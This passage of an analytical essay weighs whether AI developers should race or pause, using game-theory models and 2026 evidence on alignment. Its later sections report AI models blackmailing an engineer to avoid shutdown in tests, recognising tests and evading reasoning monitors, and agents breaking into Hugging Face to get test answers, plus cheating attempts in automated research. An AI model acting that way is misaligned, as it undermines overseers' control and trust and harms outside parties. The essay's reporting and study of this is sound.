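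It is too early to say whether the signal worked. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining performance and proposed that developers commit to common limits. On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's record "in kind" and offered to work on shared measures. Companies rarely release such data, so both made a real concession, but neither has stopped a training run because the other did.

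Signals can also encourage rivals to speed up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that by staying at the front Anthropic draws others into the race for superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. If so, slowing down alone does some good that a calculation would miss if it assumed rivals' speed was fixed, because it gives them less reason to hurry.

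### When somebody else would do it anyway

The third premise is a case of a more general excuse, that a person may do something harmful if somebody else would do it anyway. Philosophers discuss this as replaceability. Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) examines the excuse through cases such as a scientist who considers a job developing chemical and biological weapons and knows that another scientist will take it if he refuses.

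Glover judged acts by their consequences, so he could not dismiss the excuse. If the weapons will be the same either way, refusing does not prevent them. But he thought people relied on it too readily, because they forget side effects, such as how a refusal influences other people, and treat very small effects as no effect.

Glover illustrated the second mistake with a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. A hundred bandits come, and each takes one villager's bowl. The next time, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. Each bandit can now say that no villager would notice the loss of one bean, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover argued that each bandit is responsible for a fraction of the harm, even if nobody can perceive that fraction. By the same reasoning, a delay of two or three days is worth something.

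Derek Parfit's reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) went further, arguing that it is a mistake to look only at the effects of each act separately. If two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him, neither shooter made a difference to whether he died. Parfit held that both still acted wrongly, because together they killed him. If the frontier developers could together avoid a catastrophe by stopping, then on this view none of them can excuse itself on the grounds that the others would have continued anyway.

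Parfit's reply gives developers a strong reason to seek an agreement, but it is less helpful to a developer that has sought one and failed. That developer also has a better excuse than Glover's scientist, because it claims that its replacement would do the work more dangerously. Bernard Williams described such a case in 1973, in which a chemist called George can refuse a job in weapons research only by leaving it to someone keener. Williams thought that even if taking the job had better consequences, a moral theory that makes the question easy misses something about George's own responsibility for what he does.

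Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doubts that developers can judge who would be a worse replacement. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), he compares careful companies that want to build dangerous AI before others do with people who openly want their own side to dominate. Both groups believe they are the good ones and so should accelerate. If every group that trusts itself acts on this belief, they all accelerate.

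### Full and partial replacement

How much a developer can delay AGI by holding back alone depends on how much of its work others take over. Suppose the field would reach AGI in 24 months, with Careful doing a quarter of the work. If Careful stops and nobody replaces its work, the field progresses at three-quarters of its old speed and needs 32 months. If others replace 60 per cent of its work, the field progresses at 90 per cent of its old speed and needs about 27 months.

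Stopping also adds risk, because someone less careful then builds AGI first. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, illustrated this with an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome if Anthropic builds AGI quickly and a 60 per cent chance if anyone else does. With those figures, stopping adds 20 percentage points of risk, so the extra time would have to remove at least that much risk to justify it.

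| Share of Careful's work that others replace | Time to AGI | Delay gained | Risk each month of delay must remove to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24 months | None | Stopping cannot break even |
| 60% | 26.7 months | 2.7 months | 7.5 points |
| 20% | 30 months | 6 months | 3.3 points |
| 0% | 32 months | 8 months | 2.5 points |

The third premise is plainly true in the top row, and in the others it depends on how useful a month of delay is. The last column assumes that Careful would certainly win if it raced. If it had only an even chance, stopping would add 10 points of risk and every figure in the column would halve. If Yudkowsky is right that all developers are about equally dangerous, stopping adds no risk, so any delay is a gain.

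If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would probably make up for only part of the slowdown because, as the AI Futures Project points out, they would have less to copy.

Rivals in the same country may come closer to replacing all the work a developer gives up, because companies there compete for the same researchers and chips. A developer that closed down would release both to its rivals. But one that stopped only its capabilities research could keep its staff and chips, leaving much less for others to take over.

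### A pause that can end

Most of the 2026 debate over stopping alone concerned a cruder plan, in which careful companies must "Stop Unilaterally" and "Raise Awareness" even if they expect the race to continue without them. Alexander (2026) criticised this plan in *Against SURA*. He would prefer a global pause. If that fails, he wants the careful companies to be as far ahead as possible, so that they can pause together and use their lead to work on safety. He argues that stopping now would give up this fallback for little or no extra chance of a global pause.

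Häggström rejects the comparison of outcomes. In his view, anyone on course to destroy the world must take every chance to delay it, whatever others do, and he criticises Anthropic for being unwilling to adopt longer waiting periods unless its rivals do too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues less absolutely that people building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to continue, and so must prove that stopping would be worse. Amodei accepts a version of this duty. He has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, presumably because its lead would then protect no one.

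*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes a conditional pause. A leading company would announce that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities research too. It would move the staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them, and would resume training if other companies did not follow. One company can do this sooner than several could agree on a joint pause, because it can define the pause to suit its own teams and improve the definition later.

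In such a pause, the company risks only as much of its lead as it chooses to give up, and its rivals' response would be the first direct evidence on whether restraint that requires sacrifice spreads. Irving acknowledges that a conditional pause poses a difficulty, because the company would have to judge from ambiguous signs whether its rivals were really slowing down, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

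## When rivals race and when they wait

Irving's conditional pause works only if other companies would rather wait than rush once one has stopped. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard models of this situation, which differ in how much outside force it takes to make rivals wait.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by rushing, whatever the other does. So both rush, even though they would prefer that both waited. Only something outside the game, such as an enforceable law, can stop them. The name comes from two suspects who would each gain by betraying the other, although they would be better off if both kept silent.

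In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a rabbit alone. Each should hunt the stag if the other will, and the rabbit if not. If waiting is like hunting the stag and rushing is like hunting the rabbit, it is stable for both rivals to wait or for both to rush, because neither gains by changing course alone.

If AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, weak institutions lead almost directly to a race. If it is a stag hunt, two rivals could hold back without anyone forcing them, as long as each expected the other to do the same.

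Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the case for racing but describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defends that description on the grounds that states care more about their strength relative to a rival than about absolute safety, and that domination by the rival is a more immediate danger than misalignment. Grace argued in 2022 that the kind of game depends on the level of risk. In one of her examples, any attempt to build AGI has a 50 per cent chance of destroying everything, and a player should build only if its rival is building.

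### One example, two games

Carlsmith gives a set of figures that can produce either game. Suppose you expect a 50 per cent chance of extinction if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if your rival does, and 10 per cent if both of you wait. Extinction is worth 0, a world shaped by your victory is worth 1, and a world shaped by your rival's victory is worth some number *v*. If both of you wait and survive, the outcome is worth the midpoint between 1 and *v*. If both rush, each is equally likely to be first. Your rival's estimates and values mirror yours. The values are only illustrative.

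| What happens | Your payoff if *v* = 0.5 | Your payoff if *v* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| Only you rush | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 |
| Both rush | average of 0.50 and 0.20 = 0.35 | average of 0.50 and 0 = 0.25 |
| Only your rival rushes | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.4 × 0 = 0 |

With *v* at 0.5, the game is a stag hunt. If your rival waits, you get 0.675 by waiting and 0.50 by rushing. If your rival rushes, you get 0.20 by waiting and 0.35 by rushing. Waiting has the higher expected payoff once the chance that your rival waits exceeds 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.175), or about 46 per cent.

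When *v* is 0, you consider your rival's victory no better than extinction, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If your rival waits, your payoff is 0.50 from rushing and 0.45 from waiting. If your rival rushes, your payoff is 0.25 from rushing and 0 from waiting.

The game changes when *v* is one ninth, so a rival's victory has to look almost as bad as extinction before rushing is always better. The result also depends on the other figures. If waiting left a risk of more than a third instead of 10 per cent, the game with *v* at 0.5 would also become a prisoner's dilemma. If waiting together led to a world worth 0.6 when *v* is 0, the payoff for waiting would rise to 0.54 and the game would become a stag hunt. People who disagree about which game this is often disagree about how bad the rival is and how much safer extra time would make AGI.

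### Expectations that fulfil themselves

Suppose that in the stag hunt each side thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the other will wait. Both rush, and each takes the other's behaviour as proof that it was right. If each had thought the chance was 50 per cent, both would have waited and felt equally vindicated, even though the technology, the danger and the two governments' values were the same.

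Carlsmith warns against announcing that opponents will obviously defect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise object that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. Arguing for racing on the grounds that a rival is determined to race can help make the rival determined, especially if officials argue this in public.

Friendly announcements do less good than hostile ones do harm, because a player that secretly intends to rush also has an incentive to promise restraint. It gets 0.50 if its rival waits and only 0.35 if its rival rushes. Pausing when that sets the player back, or letting inspectors in, is better evidence of its intentions than a promise.

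### What a weak regulator can do

Adding a regulator to the prisoner's dilemma introduces an expected penalty for rushing, *d*, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by the size of the punishment. It is measured on the same scale as the other payoffs.

If both players are waiting, either would gain 0.05 by rushing, so any *d* above 0.05 keeps them waiting. If both are already rushing, a player that stops alone loses 0.25, so *d* has to exceed 0.25 to stop the race. A regulator that catches one offender in five and takes away half the value of victory imposes an expected penalty of 0.10. This is above 0.05 but below 0.25, so weak regulation may keep rivals waiting even though it could not stop them once they were racing.

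This is a reason to introduce even modest rules before a race starts. It offers less reassurance in 2026, because a race is already under way. A weak penalty would still help if the game were a stag hunt. With *v* at 0.5 and no penalty, waiting is your better choice only if the rival is more than 46 per cent likely to wait. An expected penalty of 0.05 lowers that threshold to 31 per cent.

Any penalty meant to deter racing must take effect before the winner becomes too powerful to punish. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that without a deterrent, racing is rational even when it might kill everyone, and proposes private liability to deter it. Nobody could sue after an extinction, but the same alignment failures can also cause smaller disasters, and a developer that fears having to pay for those has a reason to hold back a system that might cause extinction.

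The penalty also has to apply to both players. If only one is regulated and *v* is 0, the other always rushes. The regulated player rushes too if the penalty is below 0.25, but with a penalty above 0.25 that player waits and its rival wins. A national regulator can therefore change the game between two companies in its own country, but acting alone it cannot change the game between its country and another in the same way.

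### The trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind a national race to superintelligence already imply a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what else follows from them.

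They find three dangers. First, a nuclear power that expected a rival's superintelligence to cancel its deterrent might attack the project before it was finished. Second, the makers might lose control of the system, and one able to defeat every army would be the worst kind to lose control of. They also think that a decisive advantage requires a very fast jump in ability, which is when control is hardest. Third, even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's democracy as easily as its enemies, and that democracy may be much of what the state was racing to protect.

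Both states would therefore prefer that neither built superintelligence, and each would build it only if it expected the other to. In the example above, the third danger makes winning the race less attractive relative to waiting, which moves the game away from a prisoner's dilemma.

They conclude that checks on compliance could be far from perfect, because the more a state benefits from mutual restraint, the less sure it needs to be that its rival will cooperate. This is right if the benefit also makes cheating on a waiting rival less attractive. But how sure a state needs to be depends equally on how much it loses by waiting while its rival builds. In another of their examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control, and that if it holds back there is a 20 per cent chance China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing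 control. It therefore builds, and would wait only if convinced that China was more than 90 per cent likely to refrain.

Supporters of racing make a similar point about instability. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms control agreement around superintelligence would be fragile because it would be too easy and too tempting to break out of. Hunter Ash contrasted AGI with nuclear weapons, which a country can own without using. With AGI, Ash wrote, "Making it and “firing” it are the same action", so a country that discovers the other side has cheated has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that the logic of deterrence fails unless the risk of doom is well above 50 per cent.

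*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher that quotes both of them, replies that fear of its own AI can stop a country from building even if retaliation is impossible. If nobody builds, the payoff is 0. A country that builds alone gains *W* if its AI is aligned and loses *D* if it is not. Its expected payoff is therefore negative once the probability of misalignment exceeds *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*). This threshold is 50 per cent if *D* equals *W*, and 10 per cent if *D* is nine times *W*.

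This answers Ash's claim about the kind of game, but much of the worry about cheating remains. Suppose doom is nine times as bad as losing to the rival's aligned AI, and keep the post's other assumptions, including that losing is as bad as winning is good. If the risk of doom is exactly 10 per cent, a country would wait only if it were certain that its rival was waiting too. At 20 per cent, a 44 per cent chance that the rival was waiting would be enough. So when the risk is only just high enough to make an agreement possible, each country must be almost certain that the other is keeping it.

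### How careful a racing team can afford to be

The best-known formal model leaves out the option of waiting. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) assume that somebody will build a powerful AI and ask how many precautions the winner will have taken.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winning team's safety level is the probability that its AI works; otherwise the AI causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so at an enmity of 1 it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

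If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead. When the leader chooses safety *s* and is ahead by *Δ*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, for a payoff of about *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). The two payoffs are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, and if the leader chooses more safety than that, the second team does better by overtaking it. With an enmity (*e*) of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the winning AI has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

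The table uses the model's formulas with an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 2, which means natural ability can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster with two teams | Risk of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

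More teams make the race more dangerous in most cases, since each team is less likely to win and has a closer rival to worry about. This does not hold when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues with the related result that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed.

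Lower enmity between teams always helps. Halving it cuts the risk from 42 to 23 per cent for two fully informed teams, and from 67 to 45 per cent for five. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. But when capability hardly matters, every team drops all its precautions.

They were surprised to find that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's abilities. A team that knows nothing about anyone's ability has little reason to think that a small cut in safety will decide the race. A leader that sees a rival just behind it has a clear reason to cut corners. The only partial exception is when enmity is low and ability matters little. Teams that know every team's ability can then be safer than teams that know only their own.

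The model supports one half of the racing argument, that a careful developer with a large lead can be safer than one with a close rival. It does not show that developers had to start racing, because it gives them no way to wait together. Its teams also make only one choice each and never react to what they see.

### Rivals who can respond

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to racing at full speed. Safety research advances at its own steady rate. There is no danger as long as the more capable company stays within what that research can handle. Once it gets ahead, a disaster may permanently end both companies' profits.

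In one of their illustrations, safety advances at half the companies' top speed. A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. If both companies race instead of keeping pace with safety, they each advance 0.5 faster, and their profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1), or 0.5. If a company slows down while its rival races regardless, it gives up growth of 0.5 × 2, or 1. These two numbers are the boundaries between three outcomes:

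- If the effective rate of disaster is below 0.5, neither company will keep to a safe pace for good.
- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both stable, as in a stag hunt.
- Above 1, permanent racing is no longer stable but pacing is.

In the middle range, each company can keep to a safe pace because it knows that cheating would lead the other to start racing. Faster safety research and more patient companies make a safe pace easier to keep, though a race can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities.

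Secrecy is harmful in this model. A company that can keep a new AI system secret for months can gain a lasting lead before its rival responds. Letting outside evaluators follow internal progress shortens that delay. Fudenberg and Koh assume that companies can use what they learn to respond to a rival, and the prospect of a response discourages cheating. This is why they reach the opposite conclusion to Armstrong and colleagues. Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide to frontier developers, which release AI systems every few months and watch one another closely. A final dash to AGI, after which nobody could respond, would be closer to Armstrong and colleagues' model.

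The companies in the model count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. Everyone else would bear most of the harm, so at some levels of risk the companies race even though the public would want them to stop. This gives a reason to regulate them even if they are perfectly rational.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, apply similar reasoning to countries. A country that accelerates while its rival does not raises its chance of being first, but also creates an expected loss that both share. If its chance rises from 50 to 80 per cent, its expected gain is 30 per cent of the difference in value between coming first and coming second. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds the shared loss, and a stag hunt if it does not. Even a very large prize may not justify accelerating, because accelerating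 only improves the chance of winning it.

Abraham and colleagues also let countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. If AGI seems far off, the ordinary returns from careful development can outweigh the temptation to cheat. As it gets closer, the final prize and the final danger matter more. A larger prize then makes restraint harder, while a greater danger makes it easier. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) likewise finds that cooperation becomes possible once the model includes risks that accumulate over time.

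### Leaders and laggards

Most of these games treat the two sides as equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, instead give one country a lead, and assume a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if a country races and wins. They find four possibilities: a prisoner's dilemma or something like it, a stag hunt, a case in which both sides wait whatever the other does, and a case in which the leader waits while the laggard races to overtake it.

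Suppose the winner takes everything, uncertainty about the technology is moderate, and the leader would win four times in five if both sides raced or both waited. Under the paper's formulas, the leader prefers to wait, whatever the laggard does, once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds about 0.27 times the value of a safe victory. The laggard won't wait, even if the leader does, until the harm reaches about 1.8 times that value. Between these two thresholds, the laggard races while the leader waits.

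The leader is not making a mistake here, although the situation resembles the third premise's case of a careless developer. "Pausing" in this model means continuing with full precautions, and the leader still wins about 65 per cent of the time. Speeding up would raise its chance of winning but make its AI more dangerous. A leader that stopped work completely would fare worse.

Grace also found that rushing is not always the right response to a rival that rushes. In one of her models, AGI built without safety work has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and a further 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival spends nothing on safety, but gets half the benefit of anyone else's safety research. The better side does best by putting all its effort into safety, even though this cuts its chance of winning from 50 per cent to zero. She chose the numbers herself, and the result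 depends on the rival using the research.

### Players who do not believe in the risk

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries agree about the danger, as do most of the other models. Carlsmith points out that a player who thinks the danger is imaginary may rush no matter what others do, and may not even want an agreement.

In the payoff example, one such player is enough to make both sides rush. Suppose *v* is still 0.5, but the rival thinks there is no risk of extinction. It expects 1 if it rushes alone, 0.75 if both rush, 0.75 if both wait and 0.5 if only the other side rushes. It gains 0.25 by rushing whatever the other side does, and it sees no benefit in a deal. The other player, who believes in the risk and knows the rival will rush, expects 0.35 from rushing and 0.20 from waiting, so it rushes too. To deter the rival, a regulator would need an expected penalty above 0.25,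 even though two believers with the same values might have needed none.

Most leaders of frontier developers publicly acknowledge the risk. Amodei and Musk have both put it at 10 per cent or more, according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that it is not zero. But their private payoffs may differ from everyone else's. A commenter on the post observed that for an individual leader, reaching superintelligence quickly could mean living more or less for ever instead of dying of old age. Such a leader might accept a risk that a country should refuse.

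A country does not have a single set of beliefs either. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president also plays a game against the other party, with an election every four years, and may prefer a visible lead now to a safer world later. They think governments have become more worried since 2023, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and the new AI safety institutes. The American record is less steady, as the Trump administration's reversal after Mythos shows. A government that changes its mind so quickly can switch from always rushing to being willing to wait if its rival does, and back again just as fast.

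## Whether speed costs more safety than being first gains

The danger of a hurried AGI is an assumption in the models of rivalry. The racing argument makes two claims about that danger, which a short calculation tests. The first is that a careful developer can still align an AGI at racing speed. The second is that the race adds less risk than the careful developer removes by winning.

Let *w* be the chance that the careful developer builds AGI first, *a* the chance that its AGI is aligned, and *b* the chance that a rival's AGI is aligned if the rival gets there first. Then:

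chance of a good outcome = *w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *b*

The formula assumes that somebody builds AGI and that the first AGI determines the outcome. Suppose, using invented figures, that *a* is 0.55 and *b* is 0.40. If the careful developer holds back and has a 0.1 chance of being first, the total is 0.055 + 0.36, or 0.415. If it races and raises that chance, *w*, to 0.5, the total is 0.275 + 0.20, or 0.475, a gain of six percentage points. But if the faster race also leaves everybody less time for safety work and lowers both *a* and *b* by 0.06, the total is 0.415, the same as if the developer had held back.

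In general, racing helps only if the rise in *w*, multiplied by the safety margin *a* − *b*, exceeds the safety lost to speed. That loss is the average fall in *a* and *b*, weighted by each side's chance of winning. The table shows the largest loss that the gain from racing can offset.

| Rise in the careful developer's chance of being first | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 15 points | Margin of 30 points |
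|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 40 points | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 80 points | 4 | 12 | 24 |

Even if racing took a developer from no chance of winning to certain victory, it would not justify losing more safety than the margin. If rivals speed up as much as the developer does, *w* does not rise, and any safety lost brings no benefit. A race does less damage if it harms only the careful developer's own safety work. In the example, that developer wins half the time, so it could lose up to 12 points of its own safety and still break even.

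The same arithmetic applies to slowing down. Suppose delaying a model cuts a leading company's chance of being first from 0.35 to 0.30. With a margin of 15 points, the delay loses 0.75 of a point, which the company recovers if the extra time raises *a* by 2.5 points.

### Evidence on alignment in 2026

In 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which models from several companies faced fictional dilemmas and sometimes behaved badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the behaviour of Anthropic's own models mainly to a gap in their training. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 had consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas in the dilemmas the model acted on its own with software tools.

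Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour across three tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values brought it down to about 3 per cent. The most efficient training data looked quite different from the tests, with a person facing the dilemma and the AI giving advice. It matched the best result from the test-like examples with a twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit.

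Some alignment training carries over to new situations, but training directly on the dilemmas raised scores on them without improving the audit results as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it had trained on. Hurry could lower *a* unnoticed in one way like this, because a company with little time before a release will probably train directly on the dilemmas, and its test scores will improve.

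By December, Lindsey (2026) was writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey, who leads research at Anthropic on what happens inside its models, also expects misbehaviour to become harder to catch. Developers currently catch much of it by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

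Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes a related problem, in which removing examples of unwanted behaviour from a model's training data often fails to remove the behaviour. Some of Gemini's unwanted behaviours came from the older model that had written its training examples. Replacing that model's answers to certain questions with another model's removed the behaviours, but deleting the questions did not. Engels and Nanda still do not know which features of the data transmit the behaviours. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors at OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes a way to measure which training pressures make misaligned traits more common, which developers would like to know before they train an AGI.

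Test scores may also overstate how well models behave outside tests. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda recalls that Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared perfectly aligned in Anthropic's tests for misalignment because it had realised that they were tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November 2026, reports more signs than before that the model knew when it was being tested. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

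The most serious failure of the year was a real attack in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently to obtain the answers to a test of hacking ability. METR's investigation found that the incident was much larger than people had thought, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 700 agents attacked the company over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

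Amodei accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries about more capable agents that are no better aligned. In September he wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of them might be able to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The agents in this incident seem to have been pursuing only a high score, but they did so together, against their developer's intentions and at an outsider's expense. OpenAI is one of the companies that would have to align an AGI while racing.

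In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic's Evan Hubinger judges most current language models to be "pretty well aligned". Hubinger would probably choose the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of an average person, but is still very worried about future models.

Reasonable people could read the evidence and choose 0.3 or 0.8 for *a*. The fourth premise requires only a worthwhile chance of success, so the evidence does not refute it. But the evidence strongly suggests that a developer in a hurry would not know whether it had succeeded.

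### How much safer the careful developer is

The margin *a* − *b* matters as much as *a*, and less is known about it. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, published an *AI Safety Index* in which outside experts graded the safety practices of seven companies. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, while OpenAI received a C and Google DeepMind a C−. Meta and xAI received Ds, and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and DeepSeek received Fs. No company scored above a D on planning for existential safety, the category closest to misalignment risk.

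These grades rate companies' practices, not their chances of success, and are more than a year old. Still, they suggest that the leading companies are close to one another and some way ahead of the rest. Incident records don't separate the leaders much either. METR has documented dozens of cases of agents acting against their developers' intentions, and The Decoder notes that they come from all the major AI companies. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude, both in tests and in use inside the company. Incident counts would be a poor way to rank companies anyway, because the companies that look hardest find the most incidents.

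The value of *b* is the average chance that a rival would align its AGI, weighted by how likely each rival is to win if the careful developer does not. People who favour racing tend to compare the careful developer with only the most reckless rival, which can make the benefit of winning look too large. Suppose the careful developer has a 0.55 chance of aligning its AGI, its closest rival has a 0.50 chance, and a reckless company has a 0.10 chance. If the careful developer loses, the closest rival wins nine times out of ten and the reckless company wins the rest, so *b* is 0.46. The careful developer's margin is then 9 points, compared with 45 against the reckless company alone. Raising *w* by 40 points would add only 3.6 points to the overall chance that AGI is aligned, so racing helps only if the safety lost to speed lowers that chance by less than 3.6 points.

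The margin is wider if all the careful developers would hold back together, because the winner would then come from the reckless group. This scenario is the most favourable to the third and sixth premises. But the reckless companies are further behind, so the careful ones could slow down for a while before a reckless one overtook any of them.

Uncertainty about the difficulty of alignment narrows the margin further. Suppose there is a 35 per cent chance that alignment is easy enough for any developer and a 35 per cent chance that it is too hard for any of them at racing speed. Care then makes a difference only in the remaining 30 per cent of cases. If the careful developer succeeds in two-thirds of those cases and its rivals in one-sixth, their overall chances of success are 0.55 and 0.40, as in the first example. The large difference in competence therefore gives the careful developer an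 overall advantage of only 15 percentage points.

The formula also shows how much a developer can achieve by sharing its safety research. A published method that raised both *a* and *b* by six points would do as much good as raising the careful developer's chance of being first from 0.1 to 0.5. If rivals gained more from the method than the careful developer did, the margin would also narrow, leaving less reason to race. Rivals would have to adopt the method, though, and some would not.

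### What extra time buys

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when campaigners first proposed one in 2023, because nobody could have said what to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or hacking. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He thinks today's models offer almost endless insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them even a year or two more before models reached critical levels of ability, and they spent that time on alignment.

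The work on blackmail supports this view. Anthropic discovered the problem by testing a model that could act on its own, and the remedies came from experiments on such models. Anthropic reports substantially better alignment starting with Claude Opus 4.5, which was released about six months after Claude 4 came out in May 2025.

However, a company could use Amodei's reasoning to put off slowing down indefinitely, because if the models of 2026 are more instructive than those of 2023, the models of 2028 should be more instructive still. He would presumably answer that developers have to slow down while mistakes are still recoverable. He also thinks that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors, which leaves developers less time to act on what they can learn from the current models.

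Much of the hope for faster safety research depends on AI doing the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults in smaller AI models, such as deception and flattery. Claude searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the model and tested the result, then tried again. Its best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. They also worked on tests that Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

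Claude did better than 28 experienced human researchers. On deception it closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap, compared with 20 per cent for six people working on the same problem. The comparison is unfair to the people, who had at most eight hours and could not revise their methods after seeing the results. In another experiment, Anthropic had the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. If this continues to work, each generation of AI could help align the next.

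The results are less reassuring about the problems an AGI would pose. All ten faults already had public tests, so a score could show whether a method worked. On flattery, 98 per cent of Claude's proposals used one published technique, which suggests it is better at refining known ideas than at finding new ones. Anthropic also found attempts at cheating in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, and warns that its method of detecting them may fail with future models. Chen and colleagues chose measurable faults partly because work on them is safer to automate. On other problems, such as how to supervise a system more capable than its supervisors, people have to judge the work themselves and can miss an AI researcher's mistakes.

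Automated research does not clearly favour either speed or delay. It needs capable models, which is a reason to build them. But it also makes each month of delay more valuable, since AI labour may achieve in a month what once took people a year. Carlsmith, who regards automated alignment research as very important, says that the time AIs have to do it still matters. The worst combination would be for AI to speed up capabilities and the measurable part of safety while the part that needs human judgement takes as long as ever.

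### The cost of waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might save most of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long people alive today should want to wait for it if only their own lives count. He argues that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, and he rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

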